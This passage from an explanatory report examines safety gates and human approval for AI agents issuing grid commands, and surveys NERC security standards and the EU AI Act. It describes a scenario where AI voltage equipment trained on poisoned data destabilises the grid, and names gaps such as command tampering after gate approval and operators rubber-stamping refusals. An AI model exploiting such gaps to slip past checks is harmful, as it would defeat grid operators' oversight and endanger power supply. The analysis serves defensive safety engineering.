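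A margin that works on ordinary days can fail more often during faults, as it did in Bahi and Masrur's simulations. The comparisons therefore have to include disturbances, or the utility has to use a wider margin when conditions are unusual. The comparisons also can't reveal a constraint that nobody wrote down, because they test only the quantities that the gate predicts.

### The rules for North America's grid

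NERC's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards appear to contain no requirements specific to AI. Stewart and colleagues likewise find no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector. A NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations offers nonbinding advice.

General rules still apply to AI agents. The CIP standards cover computers according to the harm they could do to the grid, including harm within 15 minutes of a failure or misuse. They would almost certainly cover an agent that can open transmission lines, so its owner would have to control access to it, but they might not cover one that only helps plan next month's maintenance. NERC also requires certified operators in transmission control rooms, but this requirement doesn't specify how carefully they must examine an AI's proposal. None of these rules requires a utility to show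 that an agent's commands are physically safe.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reviews whether the security standards keep up with new risks, including AI, but makes no recommendation specific to AI. In one scenario, automatic voltage equipment learns from poisoned training data and moves transformer taps back and forth, causing instability and load shedding. Buchanan's slides on the project, *CIP Roadmap* (2026), report an industry survey with 88 responses that ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 risks. Supply chains, ransomware and insiders ranked highest. The ranking reflects how utilities saw the risks in mid-2025, when few used AI for control.

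Some of the roadmap's other recommendations matter more for AI gates than its treatment of AI. NERC notes that common grid protocols such as DNP3 often lack encryption and integrity checks, and that messages may cross networks owned by telephone companies. The current standard protects links between control centres but not links from a control centre to a substation. An attacker could change "open line B" to "open line C" after a gate in the control centre has approved the command. *TwinGridShield*'s theorem assumes that this can't happen. NERC recommends a study that could lead to extending the protection to these links.

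Cloud computing is another obstacle, since many LLMs run on their developers' servers. NERC has made its project on cloud services a high priority. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of more flexible standards that would exist alongside the current ones.

New rules take a long time. In March 2026, FERC, the US energy regulator, approved 11 revised security standards in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The standards cover virtualization, the common practice of running several virtual computers on one machine, and came from NERC's Project 2016-02. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim as saying that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards.

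### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if their providers intend them as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and make the system record events automatically. They must also design it for human oversight and for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers of infrastructure systems generally assess compliance themselves, without an outside body.

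These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. A system on the market before its date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly.

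It is unclear which parts of a grid agent the Act covers. Its definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could apply to an agent that switches lines. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, an agent that lowers generation costs might not count as a safety component, even if a bad command could cause a blackout.

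The gate might also fall outside the Act because a program that solves power flow equations and compares the results with fixed limits may not count as AI. The Act could then require a utility to document a learned voltage alarm in detail but impose no requirements on the program that decides whether a breaker opens. Other laws on grid operation and cybersecurity would still apply to the gate.

The Act doesn't require a mathematical proof, but a provider could use one as evidence of robustness, together with tests and records of how often the proof's assumptions held.

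### How much does human approval protect?

Both sets of agency guidance and the AI Act rely heavily on human oversight. This makes sense for planned work, because an operator who has an hour to consider opening line B can run an N-1 study, call the repair crew and ask a neighbouring control room about its lines.

If an operator needs two minutes to check a proposal properly, there is enough time in the 15 minutes available for many redispatch decisions, but not in the last 38 seconds before the Iberian blackout. At two minutes per check, an agent that makes a proposal every five minutes takes up 24 minutes of an operator's hour. Three such agents would require 72 minutes of checking every hour, which is more than one operator can do.

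False alarms add to the operator's load. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 commands, 10 of them unsafe, to a gate that refuses 97% of unsafe commands and 22% of safe ones, roughly the rates in Xia's first test. The operator receives about 228 refused commands, of which only about 10 are unsafe. An operator who finds that 19 out of 20 refusals are mistaken may start to override them without much thought. The gate would probably refuse fewer safe commands if fewer requests were near the limit. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real problems, and warn that mistaken alarms can distract staff and cause further errors.

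AI may also reduce operators' mental load. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation, including how it could help with data overload and the growing mental demands on operators. An agent that combines 50 alarms into one accurate explanation gives the operator more time to think. But this help can also lead operators to rely too much on the AI, the other danger that CISA and its partners describe. Operators may miss whatever the AI misses, and they may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. The cases that the AI hands back to them are also likely to be the hardest.

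Safety engineers in the process industries often assume that a trained operator with enough time fails to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. If a gate misses one unsafe command in 1,000, such an operator, checking each command independently, would reduce this to one in 10,000. But if the operator approves whatever the gate has passed, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Approval also adds no protection when the operator and the gate share an error. In 2003, a MISO operator wrongly believed that the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service, and that operator's approval would not have stopped an unsafe command based on the same mistake.

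The approver therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's summary. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors. An operator also has to compare the proposed command with the original request, since a safe command may still not do what was requested.

For fast decisions, people can approve limits in advance instead of individual commands. Google's operators did this when they wrote the constraints for the cooling system. A grid operator might allow an agent to connect shunt reactors whenever the voltage is above a certain level. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. On a grid with rapidly rising voltage, stopping can be more dangerous than acting, so the designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers in time.

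Utilities can measure how well human approval works by adding known unsafe proposals to the queue in a training simulator and counting how many the operators approve. If operators catch all of 30 representative proposals, the utility can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten. For the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to catch all of about 300.
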